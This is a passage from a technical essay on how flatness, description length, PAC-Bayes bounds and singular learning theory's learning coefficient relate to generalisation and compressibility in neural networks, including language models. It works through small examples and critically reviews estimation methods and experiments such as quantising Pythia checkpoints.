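B = −Σᵢ log Δwᵢ

apart from a constant. Their algorithm, *flat minimum search*, runs gradient descent on the training error plus λB, and adjusts λ to keep the error tolerable. The gradient of B involves second derivatives, but a fast method for computing them keeps the cost of each step within a constant factor of ordinary training.

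Two conditions fix the shape of the box. The first limits how much the outputs can change inside it. The second is that moving a single weight to the edge of the box must change the outputs by the same amount, whichever weight is moved. The box is therefore wider for weights that have less effect on the outputs.

Suppose one output changes at rate 1 with the first weight and at rate 100 with the second, and the total allowed change is q. A box with equal sides can extend only q/101 in each direction. The balanced box extends q/2 in the first direction and q/200 in the second, which gives it about 25 times the area and saves 4.7 bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argue that without the second condition, the method would only make the outputs less sensitive to the weights, which earlier methods already did.

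For f(x) = abx at x = 1, the balanced box extends q/(2|b|) in each direction along a and q/(2|a|) in each direction along b. Its area is q²/|ab|, which depends on a and b only through the slope ab. All points on a hyperbola of constant ab therefore take the same number of bits to describe, even though their Hessian traces differ. Doubling the slope adds one bit.

This cancellation occurs only when a neuron has equal numbers of incoming and outgoing weights. In the digit classifier, doubling a hidden neuron's 785 incoming parameters and halving its ten outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. It also doubles 785 sides of the box and halves ten, which shortens the description by 775 bits. The rescaling objection that Dinh and colleagues raised therefore applies to B.

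In the first experiment, networks learned from 200 noisy examples to decide whether a point's horizontal coordinate was positive. The noise made an error rate of at least 9.27% unavoidable. In ten paired runs, ordinary training exceeded this rate by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and flat minimum search exceeded it by at most 0.25. In three further tests, networks predicted the German stock index after training on 24, 228 and 320 examples. Flat minimum search did better than ordinary training, weight decay and a pruning method called optimal brain surgeon, beating the best of them by up to 63%.

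These gains are hard to attribute to flatness alone. In the first experiment, the algorithm also switched off all but one hidden neuron, leaving the smallest network that could do the task. In *Nonlinear ICA through Low-Complexity Autoencoders*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber show that part of B pushes neurons' activations, and their influence on the output, towards zero. The theory also assumes part of what one would like to prove, namely that the weights that best fit the true relationship lie in flat regions.

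### A guarantee for noisy networks

A short message about the training labels does not by itself limit the error on new examples. The *PAC-Bayes* theorem, which McAllester proved in the late 1990s, turns the KL cost into such a limit. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Fix a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of n training examples, every distribution Q satisfies

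true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/α)) / (2(n − 1))]

Here the error of Q is the average error of networks with weights drawn from Q. In a flat region, Q can spread out without raising the training error, and spreading out lowers the KL term. The theorem holds for any P, but the bound is useful only if P gives enough probability to the region where training ends.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first informative bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They trained ReLU networks on 55,000 images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then adjusted the mean and noise level of every weight to minimise the bound. They centred P on the random initial weights, which do not depend on the data. The last column uses a slightly tighter form of the theorem for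 the true labels.

| Hidden layers and labels | Parameters | KL in nats | Training error with noise | Test error with noise | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 neurons, true | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two of 1,200 neurons, true | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 neurons, random | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | Above 100% |

The KL divergence in the first row is about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 parameters. It is 39 times as large when a network of the same size is trained on random labels.

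The bounds are still at least about five times the measured error, and they apply to noisy networks, not to the trained network. They also depend on more than flatness, because the KL term grows with the squared distance between the trained and initial weights. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) gives a simplified version in which every weight has noise σ and the weights contribute ‖w‖²/(4σ²). For the model abx, this contribution is 5/(4σ²) at (a, b) = (1, 2) and 16.25/(4σ²) at (4, ½), although both compute 2x. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out that PAC-Bayes bounds based on flatness remain sensitive to rescaling.

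### Bounds for language models

The newest bounds for large language models rely mainly on compression. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) round each weight to a few bits and bound the gap between training loss and expected loss per token. Random guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats per token, so a bound on expected loss is vacuous if it exceeds that level. The paper works through a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits per parameter.

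| Part of the bound | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Size of the compressed model × loss of random guessing | 1.2 |
| Cost of preventing extreme losses | 0.5 |
| Extra loss caused by rounding | 0.1 |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guarantee is about 3.8. Flatness affects this bound through the rounding, which moves all the weights at once and here raises the loss by only 0.1. Without rounding, 16-bit weights would give a gap of about 7 nats by the same formula and a guarantee of about 9, still below 11. The bound is therefore informative mainly because the model has far fewer parameters than training tokens. Tolerance to rounding makes it much tighter.

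Finzi and colleagues evaluated their bound at four bits per parameter on models from the Pythia family. The bound improved with model size, but they left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it no longer worked after rounding. Their theoretical argument that larger models should be easier to round requires the Hessian to have no negative eigenvalues and a spectrum that falls off quickly. The measured spectra fell off fast enough, but some had negative eigenvalues. No one has yet explained why the spectrum has this shape.

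A second version of the bound estimates the information in a model from its training run, by adding up how far the loss on each new token exceeded the final model's loss on that token. It doesn't use flatness or a parameter count. The estimate grows roughly as the square root of model size. For the Pythia models it gives a looser bound than rounding does, but the trend suggests it would become tighter somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

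Both versions apply to new tokens that follow contexts from the training data, not to new documents. Finzi and colleagues report that Lotfi and colleagues' earlier bounds for whole documents required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by how many entries a model uses from a dictionary of internal features, not by flatness. Its upper bound on GPT-2 Small's loss is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. The corresponding figures for Gemma-2B are 13.60, 17.97 and 6.43. With a calibration sample of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from random guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of an optimised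 prompt rather than of learned weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) still uses the noise argument, with a Gaussian Q centred on a transformer's learned weights.

### The Laplace approximation

The message and the PAC-Bayes bound both require a choice of Q. The Bayesian *evidence*, the average probability of the data that BIC approximates, does not. With a prior π on the weights, it is

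Z = ∫ π(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw

For any Q, the expected message length n E_Q[L] + KL(Q‖π) equals −log Z plus the divergence from Q to the Bayesian posterior, which is proportional to π(w) exp(−nL(w)). So −log Z is the shortest expected message length that noisy weights can achieve, and they achieve it only when Q is exactly the posterior.

The *Laplace approximation* replaces the loss near a minimum w* with a quadratic and treats the prior as constant there. Along an eigenvector with curvature κᵢ, the integral of exp(−½nκᵢt²) over t is √(2π/(nκᵢ)), where π is now the number. Multiplying the N integrals and taking logarithms gives

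log Z ≈ −nL(w*) + log π(w*) − (N/2) log(n/2π) − ½ log det H

The determinant det H is the product of the curvatures. Doubling the width in one direction divides one curvature by four, which raises log Z by ½ log 4 = log 2, or one bit. Under the formula, a bowl with curvatures 99 and 1 has a description 2.3 bits shorter than a bowl with curvatures 50 and 50, even though the two have the same trace.

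A short description can still be wrong. In *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, Takeishi (2026) uses flatness to keep the neural part of a scientific model simple, but warns that this is not guaranteed to help without further assumptions about the data and the architecture.

### When one curvature is zero

A single null direction at the minimum makes det H zero, so the formula gives an infinite log Z. Taken literally, the message length would be minus infinity, and any network with a rescaling symmetry would score better than every model without one, however badly the network fitted the data.

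The error comes from integrating a constant along an infinite line. Surfaces of solutions generally extend to infinity, as Hebbar notes, so the prior has to set their extent. On the grid, once the best spacing exceeds the range R, one point is enough and the weight takes zero bits to describe, which is the minimum. With a Gaussian prior of width r, each direction adds about ½ log(1 + nκr²) to the description length, as in Sun and Nielsen's correction to BIC, and this is also zero when κ = 0. A null direction therefore needs fewer bits than a curved one, by an amount that depends on r. If nκr² is large, making the prior ten times as wide increases this difference by 3.3 bits for each null direction.

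The two-parameter model abx shows how the prior limits a valley. Suppose the data fit a slope c exactly, so that nL = ½n(ab − c)², and give a and b independent standard normal priors with density φ. For a fixed a, the loss is quadratic in b with curvature a², so the integral over b is about φ(c/a)√(2π/n)/|a|. Integrating over a as well gives

Z ≈ √(2π/n) ∫ φ(a) φ(c/a) da/|a|

The factor 1/|a| is proportional to the width of the valley at a, and the two prior densities weight each point along the valley. For c = 2 the integral is about 0.036, so with n = 10,000 the message takes 10.1 bits. The one-parameter model cx, with a standard normal prior on c, takes 9.5 bits. The extra parameter adds 0.6 bits however large n becomes, whereas BIC would add 6.6 bits at n = 10,000 and more as n grows. Making both priors in abx ten times as wide adds 1.5 bits, although the data and the valley stay the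 same.

The Laplace method works in this case if the quadratic approximation includes the prior. The prior is highest at two solutions, a = b = √2 and a = b = −√2, and applying the method at both gives a value of Z within about 5% of the integral.

If c = 0, even the integral with the prior is infinite, because 1/|a| grows too fast near a = 0, but the true evidence cannot exceed 1. The approximation fails because the two arms of the cross meet at the origin, where the curvature is zero in every direction and the loss rises only at fourth order. A description length for such points has to use the volume of the low-loss region instead of its curvature, as Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) do in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.

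## The learning coefficient: measuring volume when the Fisher matrix is singular

The low-loss region around a minimum still has a definite volume when some curvatures are zero. *Singular learning theory* describes how quickly that volume shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss goes to zero. The statistician Sumio Watanabe introduced the theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient, in 2001 and set the theory out in a 2009 book.

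### The volume law

Let K(w) be the KL divergence from the true distribution of labels to the network's predictions at w, averaged over inputs. If the network can represent the truth, K(w) is the expected loss minus its lowest possible value. Let V(ε) be the share of parameter space, weighted by the prior, where K(w) is at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to one. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, a positive rational number. The *multiplicity* m is a whole number between 1 and the parameter count N, and C is a constant. With a smaller λ the region shrinks more slowly, so more parameter settings fit well at very small tolerances.

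For K = w², the region is an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½ and m = 1. For the two-parameter bowl K = a² + b², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. In any regular model, the region is an ellipsoid with N widths proportional to √ε, so λ = N/2.

Levine contrasts these with K = a²b². Up to a factor of ½, which changes only C, this is the model f(x) = abx when the true slope is zero. The region |ab| ≤ √ε hugs the two coordinate axes. Within the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, its area is

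4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε)

so λ = ½ and m = 2. The table gives the share of the interval or square that lies within each tolerance.

| Tolerance ε | w² | a² + b² | a²b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

If the true slope is not zero, the region is a band around a hyperbola. Its width is proportional to √ε, so λ is still ½, but m is 1.

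The *local learning coefficient* λ is defined using only the volume in a small ball around one solution. On the cross of solutions for slope zero, λ is ½ at both (0, 3) and the origin, though the multiplicity differs. The Fisher matrix has rank 1 at (0, 3) and rank 0 at the origin, so its rank does not determine λ. When the model can represent the truth, λ is at least half the rank and at most N/2.

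The exponent also distinguishes between surfaces that have the same Hessian at the origin. The valley ½u² has λ = ½. For ½u² + v⁴, the region with loss below ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/2) along u and ε^(1/4) along v, so λ = ¾.

### Changing coordinates to find the exponent

λ is easy to find when K is a product of powers. Suppose K = u₁^(2k₁) × … × u_N^(2k_N), and the volume element contains the factor |u₁|^(h₁) × … × |u_N|^(h_N). Each variable u_i with k_i > 0 gives the number (h_i + 1)/(2k_i). The smallest of these numbers is λ, and the multiplicity m is the number of variables that attain it. For K = a²b², both variables give ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

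A change of coordinates turns the bowl K = a² + b² from a sum into a product. Setting a = u and b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²), and the area element becomes |u| du dv. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so the powers of u alone determine the learning coefficient, which is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This change is called a *blow-up*, and it replaces the origin with a line of directions v. Swapping a and b covers the one direction it misses, along the b-axis.

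Hironaka proved in 1964 that a finite number of such steps works for every analytic function, meaning one that equals a convergent power series near each point. This result, called *resolution of singularities*, is why λ is always rational. Algebraic geometers already knew λ as the *real log canonical threshold*.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proves that smooth changes of coordinates do not affect λ. A smooth change with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by factors between two positive constants, and constants affect only C. Rescaling a ReLU network therefore does not change λ, which answers the objection of Dinh and colleagues. It can still change the volume at a fixed ε.

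A reparameterization can change λ where it has no smooth inverse. In the earlier example w = q³, the inverse is smooth near q = 1 and q = 2, so λ stays ½ at both points even though the curvatures change by different factors. The inverse is not smooth at w = 0. If the minimum lies there, the loss w² becomes q⁶ and λ falls from ½ to 1/6, although the two models contain the same functions. Whether a small λ indicates a simple function therefore depends on how the parameters map to functions.

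### From volume to description length and test error

The evidence Z averages the likelihood over the prior. Let S be the average negative log-probability that the true distribution gives to the training labels. If we ignore random variation in the sample, each parameter setting has a likelihood of exp(−nS) × exp(−nK(w)). The second factor is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is much larger. So Z is roughly exp(−nS) × V(1/n), and the volume law gives

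−log Z = nS + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term

Watanabe proved that this also holds for random samples, under conditions described below. −log Z is also called the *free energy*. With λ = N/2 and m = 1, the formula gives half the BIC penalty, (N/2) log n.

We can now finish the calculation for which the Laplace approximation failed. The model is abx with standard normal priors on a and b, and the data are 10,000 examples with inputs of variance 1 that fit a slope of zero exactly. The integral for Z has a closed form, which gives a description length of 4.5 bits beyond nS. The corresponding figure for the one-parameter model cx is 6.6 bits, and BIC would give 13.3 for abx. The model with more parameters has the shorter description because so many pairs (a, b) have a product near zero. The log log n term makes the difference grow slowly, from 2.1 bits at 10,000 examples to 2.6 at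 a million.

Degeneracy matters more than curvature in this formula because only degeneracy affects the term that grows with n. Dividing one curvature by 100 saves ½ log₂ 100 = 3.3 bits, whether n is a thousand or a billion. If the loss is completely flat in that direction instead, λ falls by ½ and the saving is ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. The ½ log₂ n term is 6.6 bits for 10,000 examples and 15 bits for a billion.

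This comparison holds in the limit of large n, and a real dataset may be far from that limit. With a prior of width 1, a direction with curvature 10⁻⁶ adds almost nothing to the penalty until there are about a million examples, yet it adds ½ to λ. Meterez and colleagues found millions of tiny curvatures in a language model, with no boundary between small values and zero. For such a network, λ log n may greatly overstate the penalty at realistic n.

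The formula also applies to each region of parameter space separately, using that region's own loss and λ. Suppose that region A has an expected loss 0.01 higher than region B's, but a λ lower by 50. Region A has the higher posterior probability until 0.01n exceeds 50 log n, at about 55,000 examples, after which region B has the higher probability. Urdshals and colleagues describe such reversals as *phase transitions*. If the two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ gains a growing share of the posterior probability as n increases. This result concerns Bayesian learning, and gradient descent need not behave the same way.

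The coefficient also determines test error, provided that we predict by averaging over all parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The expected KL divergence from the truth to this average prediction is

λ/n

plus terms that shrink faster. With 1,000 examples, abx has an expected error of about 0.0005 nats, the same as cx, while a regular model with two parameters has 0.001. At leading order, the redundant weight costs nothing.

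This formula describes the test error, not the generalisation gap. Shirodkar gives Watanabe's result for the gap as 2ν/n, where ν is the *singular fluctuation*. In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, λ and ν both equal N/2, so the gap is N/n, as AIC assumes. In a singular model λ and ν can differ, so we can't calculate the gap from λ alone.

### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that the loss is analytic. The function exp(−1/w²) is smooth but not analytic at zero. The region where this function is below ε shrinks more slowly than any power of ε, so the function has no positive learning coefficient. Tanh networks usually meet the condition, but ReLU networks have kinks and need separate treatment. The theory also assumes a bounded parameter space, independent training examples and a prior that is positive at the best solutions.

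In its simplest form, the theory requires that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, but a variance condition can replace this requirement. Let r be the log of the ratio between the probability that the best setting gives to an example and the probability that w gives to it. The condition is that the mean of r² is at most a constant times the mean of r. As the predictions of w approach those of the best setting, the variance of r must therefore shrink along with its mean.

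The condition fails if two different functions tie for the lowest expected loss. Their total losses on n examples then differ by a random amount of order √n, which grows faster than λ log n. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) notes that the free energy has a different asymptotic form when the condition fails. The condition holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

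The theorems also assume a fixed network as n goes to infinity. The digit classifier has more parameters than training images, so the limit theorem doesn't guarantee that the formula is accurate for it.

### Exact values

For small models, λ can be found by algebra. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The number of steps grows at most quadratically with the polynomial's degree. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) derives exact formulas for λ in factor analysis, which explains correlations among many measurements by a few hidden variables.

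The most useful exact result for deep learning is Aoyagi's 2024 formula for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in succession with no nonlinearity. If the network has ℓ square matrices of width d, ℓ divides d, and the true matrix is zero, the formula reduces to λ = (ℓ + 1)d²/(4ℓ). The table applies it to four networks with d = 60, all of which can express the same functions.

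| Matrices | Parameters N | N/2 | λ if the true matrix is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 3,600 | 1,350 |
| 3 | 10,800 | 5,400 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 36,000 | 18,000 | 990 |

Adding matrices raises the parameter count and lowers λ, but if the true matrix has full rank, the formula gives λ = 1,800 at every depth. So the learning coefficient, unlike N/2, depends on the data as well as the architecture.

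For nonlinear networks, exact values are rare. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, proves an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic nonlinearity, and explains it as a shopping problem. Take one input, one output, H tanh neurons and a true function of zero. Near the point where all weights are zero, the network's output is

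Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx) = (Σ aᵢbᵢ)x − ⅓(Σ aᵢbᵢ³)x³ + …

Each coefficient is a separate quantity that the data can determine, and each contains a power of b, with exponents 1, 3, 5 and so on. An upper bound on 2λ is the number of coefficients, counted from the lowest exponent up, whose exponents sum to at most the number of incoming weights. If the sum falls short of that number, the next coefficient counts as a fraction, equal to the shortfall divided by its exponent. The total count cannot exceed the number of outgoing weights.

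With 100 neurons, the rule counts the coefficients of the ten odd powers from 1 to 19, because these powers add up to exactly 100. λ is therefore at most 5, whereas half the parameter count is 100. For a network with one input, like this one, the bound matches an exact value that Aoyagi had already found. Higher powers use up more of the total because small incoming weights hardly affect their coefficients, so extra neurons add little to λ. If the true function needs some of the neurons, their weights count in full, and the rule applies only to the surplus neurons.

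The bound can exceed the true value. For the two 60-by-60 matrices in the table, the bound is 1,800 and the true value is 1,350. For wide networks, *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives another upper bound, which grows as a power of the width with an exponent below one.

### Sampling around a trained solution

Resolving the singularities of a large network by hand is infeasible, so Lau and colleagues estimate its local learning coefficient by sampling. Suppose we draw weights near a solution with probability proportional to exp(−tK(w)), for some large t. If the volume of weights with K(w) below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the sampled values of K follow a gamma distribution with mean λ/t. We can then recover λ by multiplying the average of K, the rise in the loss, by t.

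In practice, the sampling distribution around a trained solution w* is

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

and the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*))

The second term in the exponent pulls the samples back towards w*, with strength γ. The *inverse temperature* β weakens the influence of the data so that the samples spread out. The recommended value from Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n. At this value, the average of nL exceeds its minimum by λ log n to leading order.

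The usual sampler is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD). It resembles SGD, but each step also includes the pull towards w* and random noise. One step takes about as much compute as a training step.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the true learning coefficient. They used six size groups, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, with 54 to 100 networks in each. The estimates tracked the true values across the whole range, including at solutions that SGD had found. This is good evidence that sampling can work at scale. But each network generated its own data, so the model could always represent the true function, and the sampler needed different settings for each size group. For nonlinear networks, the true coefficient is usually unknown, so it can't be used to choose those settings.

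When m is above 1, the estimate can miss the true value even with a perfect sampler. For the model abx at the origin, with γ = 1, inputs of variance 1 and data that fit a slope of zero exactly, the true value is 0.5, but the estimate is 0.38 with 10,000 examples and 0.42 with a million. The estimate approaches the true value only logarithmically as the number of examples grows.

In the quadratic approximation, the estimate is half the effective dimension from earlier, with nβ examples and a prior variance of 1/γ:

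λ̂ ≈ ½ Σᵢ nβκᵢ / (nβκᵢ + γ)

A direction contributes nearly its full ½ only if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ). Unlike the theoretical coefficient, the estimator therefore discounts directions whose curvature is small but not zero. This may be sensible for a finite dataset, but it makes the estimate depend on the chosen settings.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports an experiment in which estimates of the learning coefficient for the same trained model varied by orders of magnitude as the sampler settings changed. The paper concludes that comparisons between estimates must use the same settings.

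The choice of temperature can also affect the estimate, although the gamma calculation suggests that any large nβ should give the same answer. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that researchers often depart from β = 1/log n because SGLD behaves better at other values, and studies how this choice changes the estimates.

Step size is another source of error. If it is too small, the samples do not spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors can inflate the estimate. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that ordinary SGLD can then return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious signs of failure, whereas a version that adapts the step size to each weight fails visibly. The estimate can also be negative if the sampler reaches a point with lower loss than w*.

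Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the pull towards w* does not change the exponent under suitable conditions on γ. The known convergence theorems for SGLD also assume conditions, such as shrinking steps and long runs, that do not hold for all neural networks.

### Compression and the Pythia experiment

Urdshals and colleagues connect the learning coefficient to actual compression, in theory and then by experiment. Their theorem concerns a *two-part code*, which sends a model first and then the data, as in Hinton and van Camp's scheme. The *redundancy* of the code is the number of extra nats compared with a code based on the true distribution. They prove that some two-part code has a redundancy of

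λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term

which matches the free-energy formula.

The proof starts with a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model is within divergence ε of one on the list. Each listed distribution gets a code of length −log V, where V is the fraction of parameter space whose distributions are within ε of it. Distributions that occupy more volume therefore get shorter codes. The best ε is proportional to 1/n, by the same trade-off that set the best grid spacing for rounded weights. Substituting ε = a/n, for a constant a, into the volume law gives the result.

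The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, that there are finitely many possible outcomes, and that no outcome has a probability below some fixed positive number. It also assumes that the examples are independent. Words in a text are not independent, so the paper suggests treating each full context window as one example.

Ordinary *quantisation*, which rounds every weight to one of a few evenly spaced values, is a much cruder code. To link it to λ, Urdshals and colleagues require that a grid cell have no more volume than the low-loss region. This suggests a budget per weight of about

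(λ/N) log₂(1/ε) bits

They present this as a less formal argument, and the valley ½u² shows why it is not a proof. This valley has λ = ½ and N = 2, so at ε = 0.0001 the condition allows a grid spacing of 0.1. Rounding can move u by 0.05 and raise the loss by 0.00125, over twelve times the tolerance. Although the valley has enough volume for a grid cell, it is narrower than the cell, and a uniform grid cannot use coarse steps along the valley and fine steps across it.

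The experiment used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each saved checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues limited the weights to a range chosen to minimise the damage, rounded them to a set of levels, and found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend near there. This is a generous allowance, since such a rise cuts the typical probability of the correct token by 39%. Other tolerances gave similar patterns.

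Within each model, checkpoints with a larger estimated λ needed more levels. Straight-line fits of the critical number of levels against λ̂ had R² values of at least 0.98, though they leave out some of the plotted checkpoints. The study also excluded all checkpoints after training step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable. For the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models, it excluded the checkpoint at step 90,000 as well, because the quantisation algorithm failed there.

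In the formula, the number of bits is linear in λ, and bits are the logarithm of the number of levels, so the number of levels should grow exponentially with λ. The paper also describes the relationship as linear in bits, but its linear fits use the number of levels, so they don't test the formula directly. An exponential looks almost straight over a short range. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on an exponential curve would have an R² of about 0.99 if the number of levels doubled over the range, and about 0.97 if it quadrupled. A better test would also fit the logarithm and check whether the slope matches log₂(1/ε)/N.

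The slope could hardly match at these settings. With ε = 0.5, the formula gives λ/N bits per weight, which is only half a bit even for a regular model, where λ = N/2. For Pythia it is far less, because the estimates of λ are in the hundreds while the models have millions or billions of parameters. The formula also leaves out constants that do not matter when ε is tiny but dominate when it is 0.5.

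The sampler settings also make it doubtful that λ̂ is close to λ here. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, whereas Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when the sampler is unstable. In the quadratic approximation, a direction should contribute 0.5, but with these settings it contributes 0.25 if its curvature is 10 and only 0.045 if its curvature is 1. When all the curvatures are much smaller than 10, the estimate is close to the Hessian trace divided by 20, so it measures ordinary sharpness rather than degeneracy. The estimate also changes under rescaling, unlike λ. For the model abx with the single example x = 1, y = 2, it is about 0.17 at (1, 2) and 0.31 at (4, ½), although the true value at both points is ½. Urdshals and colleagues list the unrealistically low values among the serious problems with current practice.

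Training time is a further complication because, for most of the models, both λ̂ and the critical number of levels rise smoothly during training. Plotting the critical number of levels against the training step gives curves much like those against λ̂, so any quantity that grows steadily during training might fit about as well. Comparing models trained for equally long but with different λ̂ would show whether the critical number is related to λ̂ itself or only to training time.

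Other forms of compression gave weaker support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with larger λ̂ were mostly less compressible, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight's size gave the expected pattern, while adding equal noise to all weights gave a more complicated one, probably because the weights change in size during training. The results of removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with λ̂.

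## When a degenerate region computes a simple function, and when it does not

A solution with a small learning coefficient λ is simple in the sense that it tolerates imprecise weights, but the function it computes need not be simple in the everyday sense. The two senses agree in some architectures but not in others.

### Precision and description

In one sense, λ measures precision. By the volume law, halving a small tolerance for extra loss multiplies the volume of the low-loss region by about 2^(−λ), so locating the smaller region inside the larger one takes λ more bits. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) defines λ this way. With n examples, the relevant tolerance is about 1/n, so each doubling of the data requires λ more bits.

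The other meaning concerns the function itself, independent of any neural network. The function's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, and no algorithm can compute this length for every function.

In the model f(x) = abx, every non-zero slope ab has λ = ½, whether it is 2 or a number with a thousand random digits. We can estimate both slopes from data at the same rate, but the second takes far longer to write out.

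### Flat factorisations and low rank

Curvature does favour short descriptions in one well-understood family of models. For f(x) = abx, the smallest Hessian trace among all weights with ab = c is 2|c|. Now replace a and b with matrices A and B, so that the network multiplies its input by the p-by-q matrix M = AB. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the trace at an exact fit is

p‖B‖² + q‖A‖²

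where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Many pairs A and B have the same product, and the best pair brings the trace down to

2√(pq) × (sum of the singular values of M)

The *singular values* are the factors by which M stretches space along certain perpendicular directions, and the rank of M is how many of them are nonzero. For a 1-by-1 matrix the formula gives 2|c| again. Statisticians call the sum of the singular values the *nuclear norm* and minimise it to find low-rank matrices. A low-rank matrix has a short description. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix takes 10,000 numbers to specify in general, but only 199 if its rank is one.

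In a small example, the flattest solution also has the lowest rank. Suppose the training data give three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, all equal to 1, and the network has to fill in the fourth, x. With 2-by-2 factors, it can fit the data exactly for any x. The smallest possible Hessian trace for an exact fit is 2√((x − 2)² + 8) when x is at most 1, and 2(x + 2) when x is larger. This trace is lowest at x = 1, where the matrix has rank 1.

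| Missing entry x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Hessian trace | 8.25 | 6.93 | 6 | 8 |

The flattest solution has x = 1, the only value for which the matrix has rank one. This solution is no more degenerate than the other exact fits. The three known entries impose three independent constraints at every exact fit, so the learning coefficient of the training loss is 3/2 at all of them.

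In 2023, Gatmiry and colleagues proved a more general result for deep linear networks trained on measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. For these networks, minimising the Hessian trace is approximately the same as minimising the nuclear norm. In 2024, Ding and colleagues showed that in several problems of this kind, the flattest exact fits recover the true low-rank matrix. When the data are individual matrix entries, as in the example above, they proved only approximate recovery.

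These theorems assume that the true matrix has low rank. If the missing entry is really 5, the flattest solution is wrong. The nuclear norm measures size as well as rank, so a full-rank matrix with tiny entries can be flatter than a rank-one matrix with large ones. The preference for low rank appears only when the data fix the overall scale.

When the data determine the whole matrix, λ is also smaller for matrices of lower rank. In the earlier example of two 60-by-60 matrices, λ is a quarter smaller if the true matrix is zero than if it has full rank. So in linear networks, flatter and more degenerate minima tend to compute functions with shorter descriptions.

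### Drawing networks at random

For nonlinear networks, the best evidence comes from sampling. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied Boolean functions of seven bits. Such a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew 100 million random weight settings for a ten-layer tanh network with 40 neurons per hidden layer and recorded the function each one computed. They estimated a function's complexity from how well a Lempel–Ziv method, the kind used in file compression, could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

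The result depended on σ_w, which sets the spread of the random weights. At σ_w = 1, the probability of drawing a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−k), where k is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity k grows roughly as 2^k, so the two effects cancel, and the network was about as likely to compute a low-complexity function as a high-complexity one.

At σ_w = 8, the network is in the chaotic regime, where each layer amplifies small differences between inputs. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But there are so many more complex functions than simple ones that random draws were overwhelmingly complex. Even a slight weakening of the bias toward simple functions has a large effect. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9k), functions of complexity 100 would together be 256 times as likely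 as functions of complexity 20.

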